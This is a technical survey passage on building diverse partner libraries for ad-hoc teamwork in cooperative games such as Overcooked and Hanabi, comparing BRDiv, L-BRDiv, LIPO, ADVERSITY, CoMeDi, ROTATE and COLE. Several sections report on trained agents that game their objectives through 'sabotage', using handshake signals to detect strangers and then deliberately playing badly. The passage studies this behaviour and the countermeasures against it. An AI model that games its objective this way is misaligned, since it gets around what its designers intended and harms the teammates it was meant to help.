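Charakorn and colleagues report that LIPO found more distinct solutions than the comparison methods in two simple games, including some that earned lower rewards than the best one. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, they found that training with LIPO's partners made agents more robust.

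### How a library with duplicates can win

Rahman, Cui and Stone show that objectives of this kind can give a higher score to a library that omits some of the responses an agent needs than to one that includes them. Their example is Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the corner game that pays 10 for meeting at A or B, 8 for meeting at C or D, and 6 for some mismatches. The complete library has one pair for each corner. The incomplete library has two pairs that meet at A and two that meet at B. In its cross-play matrix, a teammate and a partner who favour the same corner earn 10, and any other combination earns nothing. Eight of the sixteen entries are therefore 10, four of them on the diagonal.

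Let $S$ be the sum of the diagonal entries and $M$ the sum of all the others. With four pairs, the BRDiv objective is $S+2\alpha(3S-M)$. Rahman, Cui and Stone analyse a version of LIPO that subtracts every cross-play return instead of only the highest, which gives $S-\alpha M$.

| | One pair per corner | A and B twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of self-play returns, $S$ | 36 | 40 |
| Sum of cross-play returns, $M$ | 48 | 40 |
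| BRDiv | $36+120\alpha$ | $40+160\alpha$ |
| LIPO, summed version | $36-48\alpha$ | $40-40\alpha$ |

Tuning $\alpha$ cannot fix the problem, because the library with duplicates scores higher for every positive $\alpha$. Its self-play returns are higher because it avoids the two corners that pay less. Its total cross-play return is also lower, with four returns of 10 adding up to 40, while the right library's eight returns of 6 add up to 48. Summing therefore penalises several partial matches more than a few perfect ones, although only a perfect match shows that a pair is redundant.

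BRDiv can score a library with duplicates higher even when the duplicates don't raise the self-play returns. In a repeated game with three actions, the right library and a library that repeats one convention both have self-play returns that total 22. The cross-play returns total 16 for the right library and 12 for the other. BRDiv scores them $22+56\alpha$ and $22+64\alpha$, so the library with duplicates again scores higher.

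For LIPO, the result depends on which version of the objective we sum. If we use the original version and take $X_{ij}$ to be the average return of the two mixed teams, the four objectives add up to $36-24\lambda$ for the right library and $40-40\lambda$ for the duplicates. The right library scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4.

But each pair maximises its own objective, not the total. Suppose the other three pairs meet at A, B and C. The fourth pair gets $8-6\lambda$ by meeting at D and $10-10\lambda$ by copying the pair at A, so it prefers D to A only if $\lambda$ is above 1/2. If $\lambda$ is above 4/3, $8-6\lambda$ is negative and the pair does better by staying away from every corner. The original LIPO can therefore work in this game, but only with a suitable weight.

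Rahman, Cui and Stone tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for LIPO in this game and chose 0.25, which is too low by this calculation. Either they ran the summed version or training failed to reach the better arrangement.

Both objectives work well when mismatches give no reward. In plain Cooperative Reaching, BRDiv scores the right library $4+24\alpha$ and the duplicates $4+16\alpha$. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues first tested BRDiv on a version in which two corners gave a reward of 1, the other two gave 0.75, and a mismatch gave nothing. There the right library scores $3.5+21\alpha$ and the duplicates $4+16\alpha$, so the right library wins whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.1. They used a fixed weight of 1, so BRDiv's objective favoured finding all four corners.

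A large penalty on cross-play can also produce partners that don't play at all. In the weighted corner game, the summed version of LIPO gives the right library a negative score if $\alpha$ is above 0.75, while players that never reach a corner score zero. BRDiv avoids this because it adds a self-play return for every cross-play return it subtracts.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* trains libraries of ten partners with a variant of BRDiv. The variant weights each partner's self-play return by 2 and each of its nine cross-play returns by −0.5. Unlike BRDiv, it does not protect against idle partners, because a partner whose cross-play returns average more than 4/9 of its self-play return would score higher by earning nothing with anyone.

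### L-BRDiv: constraints instead of a fixed penalty

Rahman, Cui and Stone's own method, *L-BRDiv*, replaces the penalty with a set of conditions. It maximises only the sum of self-play returns, $\sum_i C_{ii}$, but requires for every two different pairs $i$ and $j$ that

$$C_{ji}+\tau\le C_{ii}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{ij}+\tau\le C_{ii}.$$

Partner $i$'s return with its own teammate must be at least a margin $\tau$ higher than its return with any other teammate in the library. That teammate's return with partner $i$ must also be at least $\tau$ higher than its return with any other partner. Once a cross-play return is low enough to meet both conditions, lowering it further brings no benefit.

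In the weighted corner game, Rahman, Cui and Stone set $\tau=0.5$. The right library has self-play returns of 10 or 8 and no cross-play return above 6. Its smallest gap is $8-6=2$, so it meets every condition. In the library with duplicates, the two pairs that meet at A still earn 10 after swapping members, so the gap is zero. This rules the library out despite its higher total of 40.

L-BRDiv enforces the conditions with *Lagrange multipliers*, adjustable weights that measure how strongly each condition should influence training. It looks for

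$$\min_{a,b\ge0}\ \max_{\pi,\sigma}\ \sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[a_{ij}(C_{ii}-\tau-C_{ji})+b_{ij}(C_{ii}-\tau-C_{ij})\Big].$$

The policies maximise this expression, and the multipliers $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ minimise it. Fixing every multiplier at $\alpha$ would give the BRDiv objective minus a constant.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The algorithm picks a partner and a teammate at random, from the same pair or from different ones, and has them play.
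2. A network called the critic uses the results to improve its predictions of the return for every combination of partner and teammate.
3. The algorithm updates the two policies that played. Matched players learn to raise their return, with a weight of 1 plus the multipliers on their pair's conditions. Mixed players learn to lower theirs, with a weight equal to the multipliers on the conditions that involve their return.
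4. After every ten policy updates, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers. It raises those whose conditions fail and lowers those whose conditions hold, but never below zero.

Suppose training has produced two pairs that both meet at A. The condition between them falls short by 0.5, since $10-0.5-10=-0.5$. The learning rate in this game is 0.5, so each multiplier between the two pairs rises by 0.25 at the next adjustment.

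Let $m$ be the value of each of these four multipliers, and suppose that all others are zero. If both pairs stay at A, they contribute $20-2m$ to the objective. If one moves to C, they contribute $18+10m$. Moving is better once $m$ exceeds 1/6, so a single adjustment of the multipliers is enough to favour it, though the networks may need many updates to make the move. After the move, the conditions hold by a margin, and the multipliers fall back to zero. In the experiments, all the multipliers eventually reached zero.

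L-BRDiv doesn't need a fixed cross-play weight, but the designer still has to choose the margin $\tau$ and the number of pairs. A margin above 2 would rule out the right library in the weighted corner game. Rahman, Cui and Stone used a different margin in each of their four games, from 0.1 to 1.

Asking for too many pairs can make the conditions impossible to meet. Suppose two players must choose landmark A or B at the same moment, and the designer asks for three pairs. At least two of the partners must favour the same landmark, say A, or be indifferent. With both partners, the teammate that chooses A most often does at least as well as any other, so the two can't each have a different best teammate. At least one condition always fails, and its multiplier keeps rising.

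### What L-BRDiv found

Rahman, Cui and Stone compared L-BRDiv with BRDiv and LIPO in four games, running each method four times per game. They set the size of each library to the number of responses they believed the game required.

| Game | Responses required | Found by L-BRDiv | Found by BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-action game | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
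| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than L-BRDiv |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | 4 |

They then trained an agent on each library with RL², which carries memory from one episode to the next. The held-out partners followed scripts. There were six in the three-action game, 15 in each corner game and eight in foraging. Some always followed one convention, while others mixed several. In the three-action game, for example, three partners each always chose the same action, and the other three chose their favourite 70% of the time.

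Agents trained on L-BRDiv's libraries earned significantly more in the first three games in the table. This fits the explanation that they had learned responses the other agents lacked. In plain Cooperative Reaching, where all the methods found every corner, BRDiv's agents did slightly better, though the difference was within the uncertainty of the runs. L-BRDiv's partners sometimes moved away from their corner before reaching it, and agents trained with them were less decisive about where to go.

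These results strongly support the idea of covering different responses, but the conditions were favourable. The games were small, and most of the held-out partners used the same conventions that the libraries were meant to cover. The right number of pairs was also known in advance, which is not the case in a game like Overcooked.

Rahman, Cui and Stone had also hidden the players from each other, which kept partners from sabotaging the game.

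### Sabotage

All these methods treat a low cross-play return as evidence that two partners need different responses. But a partner can also lower its cross-play return by detecting unfamiliar teammates and deliberately playing badly with them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example from Overcooked. A cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. Its usual teammate picks the plate up, and the two cook normally. If a new teammate leaves the plate where it is, the cook does nothing useful for the rest of the episode.

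The signal, known as a *handshake*, barely reduces the original pair's returns. After the handshake, the cook may follow exactly the same strategy as other partners in the library, yet its cross-play returns are close to zero.

The corner game shows how strongly the training objectives can reward this. Suppose the players can see each other, and four pairs all meet at A, each with its own handshake. Every partner stays in the middle if it doesn't see the right signal. If we ignore the small reduction in return from signalling, the self-play returns add up to 40 and the cross-play returns to zero. This library scores $40+240\alpha$ under BRDiv, more than either library in the earlier comparison. It would also meet L-BRDiv's constraints, since every gap is 10, and would score higher than the right library, whose total is 36. The agent would learn four signals but would learn to meet at only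 one corner.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues show in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) that this happens in practice. They took four existing Hanabi players and trained new players to be incompatible with each one. In their baseline, a simple version of LIPO, the new player trained with a copy of itself in 75% of games and with the existing player in the rest, where it aimed for the lowest possible score. They counted a sabotage whenever a player played a card it already knew was unplayable.

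| Existing player | Score with baseline | Score with ADVERSITY | Baseline's sabotages per game | ADVERSITY's sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, favours hints about rank | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, favours hints about colour | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot, fitted to human play | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL, trained to avoid arbitrary signals | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

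The baseline players scored almost 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, so they knew how to play. On average, they caused 2.67 of the three failed plays that end a game. They sabotaged less with Color Bot because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. Instead, they played cards blindly, which is just as harmful but doesn't meet the strict definition of sabotage.

The baseline players also sabotaged games with existing players they had never trained against, an average of 1.57 times per game. The player trained against Rank Bot, for example, scored about 1 or less with each of the other three existing players. But the players trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot both scored about 10 with Rank Bot.

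### Hiding who the partner is

Cui and colleagues propose *ADVERSITY*, which prevents sabotage by keeping the new player from knowing whether a low score is the goal. It extends off-belief learning, a method for training players that don't rely on arbitrary signals.

After each move by the new player, the algorithm sets the real game aside for a moment and constructs an imaginary continuation. With probability $\lambda$, it pretends that the partner is the existing player and has been all along. It draws a set of hidden cards that would be likely if the existing player had made all the earlier moves, and has the existing player choose the next move. Otherwise it pretends that the partner is a copy of the new player. The new player then learns from the value

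$$w\,(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1})+\gamma^2V,\qquad w=\begin{cases}-1&\text{with probability }\lambda,\\+1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ are the rewards for the two moves and $V$ is the expected value of later play. The real game then continues from where it stopped.

The algorithm chooses the sign $w$ only after the new player has moved, so the player cannot infer it from anything it has seen. Playing a card that is certain to fail gains a little when $w=-1$ but loses more on average, since $w$ is usually $+1$. A hint that a copy would understand but the existing player would misread is rewarded in both cases.

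Cui and colleagues repeat the training at seven levels. At each level, the player interprets past moves as if its counterpart from the level below had made them. $\lambda$ falls from 0.25 to zero over the levels, so the last levels train only for a high score, but the player keeps the incompatible conventions it inherited from the earlier ones.

The resulting players sabotaged about as rarely as an ordinary OBL player makes mistakes when paired with a copy of itself. They also did much better with some of the other existing players. The one trained against Rank Bot scored 2.2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with Color Bot and with OBL. This gap suggests that its conventions clash with Rank Bot's, not that it refuses to cooperate with strangers.

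The method only works in games where players take turns, see each other's actions and have hidden information that the algorithm can fill in differently. It doesn't work in Overcooked, where everything is visible and the players move at the same time. It also takes a lot of computation, and Cui and colleagues trained a separate player against each existing one instead of building a large library.

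### Switching partners in the middle of an episode

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh designed *CoMeDi* for games without hidden information. It adds conventions to the library one at a time. Suppose the library already contains $n-1$ conventions. If an agent can choose the best of them for each stranger, then adding convention $n$ raises its expected return by at least

$$p_n\Big(J_{nn}-\max_{m<n}J_{nm}\Big),$$

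where $p_n$ is the probability of meeting a stranger who uses convention $n$, $J_{nn}$ is that convention's self-play return, and $J_{nm}$ is its return with convention $m$. The gain is large if the new convention works well by itself and no existing convention works well with it.

A saboteur makes the part in brackets large, but $p_n$ is tiny because few strangers would behave that way. Nobody can measure $p_n$ during training, so CoMeDi discourages sabotage directly. If $m$ is the most compatible earlier convention, the new one maximises

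$$J_{nn}-\alpha J_{nm}+\beta M_{nm},$$

where $M_{nm}$ is the return from *mixed play*. In a mixed-play episode, the algorithm picks a random moment to switch. Before it, each action comes at random from self-play or from cross-play with convention $m$, and the results don't count. From the switch onwards, both players follow convention $n$ and learn to score as well as they can.

Mixed play makes handshakes unreliable. In the Overcooked example, the cook can no longer tell from an untouched plate that its teammate is a stranger, because a mixed-play episode may have reached the same position before switching to the cook's usual teammate. A cook that gives up at that point loses reward.

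Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$ in the game Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces and must both move at every step. They earn a high reward for landing on the same space, up to 2 points in all, while stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention worked much better with a scripted partner that favoured the right than with one that favoured the left. The table shows the second convention's results, averaged over several runs.

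| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play return | Return with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Return with left-favouring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% | 1.23 |

Without mixed play, the new convention had the lowest cross-play return, but it made mistakes in self-play and sometimes stepped off the line on purpose. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 fixed both problems and gave the best return with the left-favouring partner. With a weight of 1, almost a quarter of cross-play games earned a perfect score, so the new convention was partly a copy of the first. The designer therefore has another weight to tune. Mixed play also covers only the positions that arise when the two conventions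 play together, so a partner may still behave badly if a stranger leads it to other positions.

CoMeDi requires a lot of play as the library grows, because each new convention has to play with every earlier one to find the most compatible. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, reduce the amount of real play with a learned model that simulates the game. They replace mixed play with simulated self-play that starts from positions reached in cross-play. Like mixed play, this trains players to stay ready to cooperate from those positions. In their experiments, the number of real game steps grew in proportion to the size of the library, and the partners were about as varied as those from earlier methods. They suggest that the same simulation could help ROTATE, which also switches between self-play and cross-play during an episode.

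### Requiring a reason for every action

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) counts ADVERSITY and CoMeDi among the methods that still suffer from sabotage. It proposes a stricter rule that every generated partner must be a best response to at least one possible teammate.

A one-step game illustrates the rule. An agent chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. A matches C and B matches D, while E loses a point whatever the agent does. A partner that only wants to lower the agent's return always plays E, so the agent learns nothing from it. The rule excludes E because it is never a best response. Against an agent that always plays A, the partner will then choose D, and the agent can learn to play B sometimes.

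To enforce the rule, the method trains each partner with a companion called a manipulator. The partner learns only to earn the highest return with its manipulator. The manipulator changes its behaviour so that what the partner learns works badly with the other players in the library. After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the partners. Lauffer and colleagues report that this avoided sabotage in several cooperative games.

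The rule still allows some handshakes. The cook with the plate is a best response to its usual teammate, who always picks the plate up, so its return with that teammate doesn't depend on what it would do if the plate stayed put. The rule would exclude this behaviour only if it required a best response from every position, including those the pair never reaches. Training may come closer to this than the written rule does if the manipulators behave unpredictably enough to lead partners into many different positions.

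### Whether to keep saboteurs in the library

Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against removing saboteurs, because real teammates may behave this way and a general method shouldn't exclude such partners in advance. A partner with a handshake counts as feasible under the usual definition, because its own teammate earns a high return with it.

This has some merit, because a person may well stop helping a teammate who ignores a customary signal, and an agent that has met only forgiving partners might never learn to look for such signals. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO's players act against anyone who behaves differently, which makes them unsuitable as teammates for people. But the researchers expected an agent trained with these players to become more willing to go along with whatever its partner did, though they had not yet tested this.

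Handshakes are arbitrary, and many are possible. Overcooked has six actions, so there are $6^3=216$ possible signals of just three actions. Each calls for its own response, so a complete coverage set would need all 216 responses. An agent that has learned four signals from its library is no better prepared for a stranger who uses a fifth. Training with such partners is also slow, as Rahman, Cui and Stone point out, because the agent gets no reward until it happens to give the right signal. If it chose actions at random, it would do so on average once in 216 attempts.

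Their experiments hid the information that sabotage depends on, so they can't settle the matter. They also list discouraging sabotage as a promising extension of L-BRDiv, so they may object mainly to ruling it out by default.

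## Libraries that grow to expose the agent's weaknesses

The methods described so far finish the library before the agent starts training, so they can check whether partners differ from one another but not whether the agent has trouble with them. The agent may learn nothing from some partners because practising with others has already prepared it for them. And if training leaves the agent with a weakness, no new partner is added to expose it.

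*Open-ended* methods build the library while the agent trains. They look for a partner with whom the current agent does badly, retrain the agent, and then look for another.

### ROTATE's game and training loop

Wang and colleagues published ROTATE in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It treats training as a game between the agent and a generator of partners:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\sigma\in\Sigma_K}\ \big[J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma)\big].$$

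The bracket is the agent's cooperative regret with partner $\sigma$, and $\Sigma_K$ contains the partners that can earn at least $K$ when paired with a best response. An agent with zero regret with every partner in $\Sigma_K$ would be the best choice for any test set drawn from it. Such an agent may not exist, as the game with two objects showed, so ROTATE's objective is to minimise the agent's worst regret.

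Each round of training has three steps:

1. ROTATE freezes the agent and trains a new partner from scratch, along with an estimate of that partner's best response. The partner learns to do well with its best response and badly with the agent.
2. It adds the partner to a store of all the partners from earlier rounds.
3. It freezes the partners and trains the agent with partners drawn uniformly from the store.

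Suppose the agent in the weighted corner game has only learned to go to A. Its regret is 0 with a partner at A, 2 with a partner at C or D, and 10 with a partner at B, so the first new partner should go to B. Once the agent can meet partners at both A and B, its largest regret is with partners at C or D, so the generator should produce one of those next.

The store keeps the agent from forgetting. Without it, an agent that had just learned to meet at B might forget how to meet at A, and training could swing back and forth between the two. When Wang and colleagues removed the store, the agent's returns with held-out partners fell in five of six tasks.

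They considered drawing the hardest partners from the store more often, but some partners stay hard however long the agent trains because their conventions conflict with other partners' conventions. The agent could spend most of its practice on them. Uniform sampling avoids this, and if the agent forgets a convention, the generator can still produce another partner that uses it.

### Why regret alone favours weak partners

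A partner that maximises regret need not be any good. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game:

| Agent's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does, so regret is zero. If the partner plays Y, the best response earns 1 and an agent that plays A with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average, so its regret is $1-p$. The generator will therefore choose Y unless the agent always plays A, even though Y gives every agent its lowest return.

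The remedy is to add the partner's best possible return to the objective, with a competence weight $\lambda>0$:

$$\max_\sigma\ \big[J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma)\big]+\lambda J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma).$$

In the example, X now scores $5\lambda$ and Y scores $1-p+\lambda$. The generator selects X whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-p)/4$, so if $\lambda$ is above 1/4, it selects X for every agent.

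Theorem 1 of the ROTATE paper gives a general guarantee. Let $R_{\max}$ be the highest return that any partner can earn with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest return that any partner can earn with the current agent. A partner that maximises the new objective satisfies

$$J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

Regret is never negative, so the most competent partner scores at least $\lambda R_{\max}$, and the chosen partner must score at least as much. Its score is $(1+\lambda)J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma)$, and $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is at least $R_{\min}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

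A designer can guarantee a competence of $K$ by setting $\lambda$ to at least $(K-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-K)$, but this can be far more than necessary. If the agent in the example always plays B, the formula gives a weight of 4 for a competence of 4, although any weight above 1/4 already leads the generator to X.

### Competence in every state

Theorem 1 covers only play with a best response from the start of an episode. A partner can therefore satisfy it and still sabotage the game in states that its best response never reaches.

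Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow corridor. It cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it stops for the rest of the episode and blocks the kitchen. The robot still counts as competent because the best response to it is to keep a distance. The behaviour could be a side effect of a safety rule, or the robot could have learned it because stopping lowers the agent's return without reducing the robot's own competence. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in states that it reaches with the agent.

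ROTATE's full objective measures regret and competence from every state that comes up in training. Let $V(s;\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $V^*(s;\sigma)$ the return from $s$ with a best response. Let $d_X$ be the distribution of states that the partner visits with the agent, and $d_S$ the distribution of states that it visits with its best response. The partner maximises

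$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_X}\big[V^*(s;\sigma)-V(s;\pi,\sigma)+\lambda_1V^*(s;\sigma)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_S}\big[V^*(s;\sigma)-V(s;\pi,\sigma)+\lambda_2V^*(s;\sigma)\big].$$

To estimate these values, ROTATE also restarts play from the middle of an episode. The best response takes over from states that the partner reached with the agent, and the agent takes over from states reached in self-play. Like CoMeDi's mixed play, this makes handshakes unreliable.

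A second theorem gives a bound of the same form as Theorem 1, with $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2$ in place of $\lambda$ and returns averaged over the states visited in training. Because the bound applies to an average, a partner may still be useless in rare states, and the bound does not cover states not visited in training.

Lauffer and colleagues require each hostile partner to be a best response to some policy, which keeps it useful for training. In their one-step game, the partner minimises the agent's return as far as this rule allows. Training can then settle only when the agent plays A and B equally often, which earns at least half a point on average with any partner that satisfies the rule. The rule still allows some handshakes. ROTATE uses a different condition, which allows competent partners that are not a best response to any policy.

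### The sabotage game

Wang and colleagues tested the per-state objective in a game of up to five rounds. In each round both players choose H, T or S. They earn 1 point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, the team loses 1 point and the game ends.

Suppose the agent always plays H with one of two partners. A steady partner always plays T. A saboteur plays T but switches to S after any mismatch. The table ignores discounting.

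| | Steady partner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Return with best response | 5 | 5 |
| Return with agent | 0 | −1 |
| Regret from the start, plus competence | $5+5\lambda$ | $6+5\lambda$ |
| Per-state objective | $6+3\lambda_1+3\lambda_2$ | $6.8+2\lambda_1+3\lambda_2$ |

When the objective counts only play from the start, the saboteur scores one point more than the steady partner, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Under the per-state objective, the steady partner scores higher when $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.8. $\lambda_2$ does not affect this comparison, because the saboteur plays perfectly in the states it visits with its best response.

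In the experiment, the players saw the full history, and the game continues after $1+4+16+64+256=341$ of the possible histories. With plain regret from the start, the last partner generated chose S with probability close to 1 after more than a third of these histories. With ROTATE's objective, the probability of S was close to zero after all 341.

Varying the weights gave results consistent with the worked example. Setting $\lambda_1=3$ and $\lambda_2=0$ eliminated sabotage, while $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=5$ left an average sabotage probability of 0.08. When the objective counted only play from the start, the average was still 0.21 with $\lambda=5$.

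### Results on six tasks

The main experiment used Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 held-out partners per task. Some partners came from self-play, some from BRDiv, and others followed hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues trained each method six times per task.

Two of the methods compared with ROTATE also create partners in response to the agent. Minimax Return follows ROTATE's loop but trains partners only to minimise the agent's return. PAIRED trains the agent, one partner and that partner's best response together, and stores no past partners. The table gives average returns, measured as the percentage of food eaten in foraging and as points in Overcooked.

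| Method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | **89.5** | **175.1** | 251.7 | **83.2** | **115.5** | **107.0** |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145.2 | 168.3 | 71.7 | 111.6 | 103.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100.3 | 175.0 | 44.8 | 66.8 | 87.2 |
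| COLE | 82.5 | 127.1 | 172.7 | 50.0 | 101.6 | 77.7 |
| PAIRED | 63.8 | 85.8 | 186.2 | 75.3 | 101.6 | 50.5 |
| Minimax Return | 19.0 | 107.9 | **258.6** | 64.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in five tasks, and in the same five when returns were normalised, but its lead was sometimes small. Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a random ROTATE run would beat a random run of each rival with a random partner. The margin of error included 50% against the runner-up in Counter Circuit (PAIRED) and in both Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination (CoMeDi).

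Minimax Return won in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. Even a hostile partner can't reduce the agent's return to zero there, so the agent learns to work independently. In foraging, where every item takes two players, agents trained with the same method ate only 19% of the food.

All the methods except Fictitious Co-Play trained for the same number of game steps on a given task, from 240 to 440 million depending on the task. Fictitious Co-Play had about 110 partners per task, slightly more than in the original study, but the published settings add up to less than half the steps of the other methods. Shorter training may explain part of its deficit.

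ROTATE's advantage could come from retraining the agent as the library grows or just from the finished library. Wang and colleagues trained a fresh agent on the finished library. It did about as well as the ROTATE agent in three tasks and worse in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The finished library is therefore useful on its own, but in some tasks the agent does better if it trains as the library grows.

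### How competent the partners should be

Raising the competence weights makes partners easier to work with, and the agent's returns in training tend to rise. Its returns with held-out partners don't always rise too. The agent generalised best with intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, and with high weights in the other three tasks.

The weighted corner game suggests one reason high weights can hurt. Suppose the agent can already meet partners at A and B, and the generator uses the simpler objective with a single weight $\lambda$. Another partner at A adds no regret and scores $10\lambda$. A partner at C scores $2+8\lambda$, because its best response earns 8 and the agent earns 6. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the generator selects another partner at A, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. A high weight therefore steers the library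 away from conventions with lower rewards, even when a stranger might use them.

### COLE: more practice with awkward partners

*Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents COLE, which grows a library by repeatedly training a new policy on a mixture of earlier ones. It does not train partners to be difficult. The final agent comes from this same line of policies.

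They designed it to address a problem they call *cooperative incompatibility*. In Overcooked, rising average returns during Maximum Entropy training hid a failure to work with particular partners. Many policies in the library still earned more with certain older policies than with the newest one.

COLE therefore gives awkward partners more weight. It records the return of every pair in the library and measures each policy's popularity as a partner with a version of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. The value of a group of policies is the average return of its pairs, with unpopular policies counting more. Each policy then gets a *Shapley value*, the average amount by which it raises the group's value when it joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. COLE inverts these values to give a probability distribution $\phi$ that favours policies that combine badly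 with others, and trains the new policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\phi}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big]+\alpha J(\pi,\pi).$$

The second term rewards the agent for playing well with a copy of itself, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. COLE also raises the probability of sampling partners it has rarely used, so that training doesn't concentrate on a few hard cases.

Li and colleagues prove that, if each round of training succeeds, the process converges to a policy that is the best partner in the library for the others. This guarantee is weaker than low regret. For example, if one policy always goes to landmark A and another always goes to B, a third that chooses between them by coin toss is the best partner for both, since it earns half a point with either while they earn nothing together. Its regret with each is still one half.

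Reweighting also can't add a convention that the library lacks. If the first policy in the weighted corner game always goes to A, the next policy can also go to A and earn 10 with both the first policy and a copy of itself, so nothing in the objective favours B, C or D.

COLE is often the weakest method in the *JaxAHT* benchmark, and *JaxAHT* gives the same explanation. COLE's agents did best with partners from ordinary self-play, which suggests that its library contains little beyond the conventions that reward maximisation finds anyway. The original tests were unlikely to reveal this. In one of them, COLE had the highest average in four of five kitchens, including 106 points in Counter Circuit against 77 for the best rival, but other methods had trained the partners to maximise reward.

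### What it costs to grow a library

Wang and colleagues estimate that training $n$ partners for $T$ updates each takes computation proportional to $nT$ with Fictitious Co-Play and ROTATE, and to $n^2T$ with BRDiv, LIPO, CoMeDi and COLE, which have to compare partners with one another. CoMeDi took about as long to produce 10 partners as ROTATE took to produce 20 or 30.

ROTATE still takes a lot of compute, because each round trains a partner and a best response from scratch. In foraging, training these two took 10 million steps per round, while training the agent took 2 million. The rounds must also run in sequence, since each partner is a response to the latest agent, whereas Fictitious Co-Play can train all its partners in parallel.

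The agent also practises less with each partner per round as the store grows. In Cramped Room, it trains for 2 million steps in each of 30 rounds. With uniform sampling, it practises with the first partner for about $2(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1{30})\approx8$ million steps, but with the last for about 67,000, or some 170 episodes. It therefore practises least with the partners that target its latest weaknesses.

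*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that avoids training each partner from scratch. GOAT uses the generative model from GAMMA, trained on records of Maximum Entropy partners. A separate adversary network searches for styles of play with which the agent has high regret. The generative model stays frozen so that the adversary cannot train it to sabotage.

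GOAT can only find partners that the model can generate. It also estimates regret by pairing each partner with a copy of itself instead of with a best response to it, which works poorly when the players need different roles. A cook that only serves soup earns nothing with a copy of itself, so its measured regret can never be positive, however badly the agent works with it.

Partners written as short programs need even less compute. *PopGen* notes that its partners add almost nothing to the compute needed to train the agent, but its library is complete before training starts.

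### Relying on an estimated best response

ROTATE has to estimate regret because the true best response is unknown. If the estimated best response plays too poorly, the regret estimate will be too low, and ROTATE may miss a partner who would expose a real weakness. Apart from sampling error, it won't identify weaknesses that don't exist, because the agent could have earned any return that the estimated best response earns.

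This problem appeared in Asymmetric Advantages. After the eighth round, estimated regret stayed below zero, which is impossible for true regret. The new best responses did worse than the agent, partly because they had too little time to train.

To check the estimates elsewhere, Wang and colleagues trained new best responses to five partners in foraging and five in Counter Circuit, for twice as long. In foraging, the new returns were at most 0.01 higher, out of a possible 0.5. In Counter Circuit, the average difference was 0.9 points, but individual differences ranged from −29 to +23. Errors that large could hide much of a weakness, since the agent's regret there typically peaked at 25 to 50 points.

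Even this check may be too lenient, because both sets of best responses came from PPO and could have the same shortcomings. In *JaxAHT*'s experiments, agents trained with many partners sometimes got higher returns with a held-out partner than a PPO policy trained for that partner alone. *JaxAHT* suggests starting the search for a best response from an agent that can already cooperate with many partners, which might also require less training than starting each one from scratch.

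## Training for the worst partner, and what can be guaranteed outside the library

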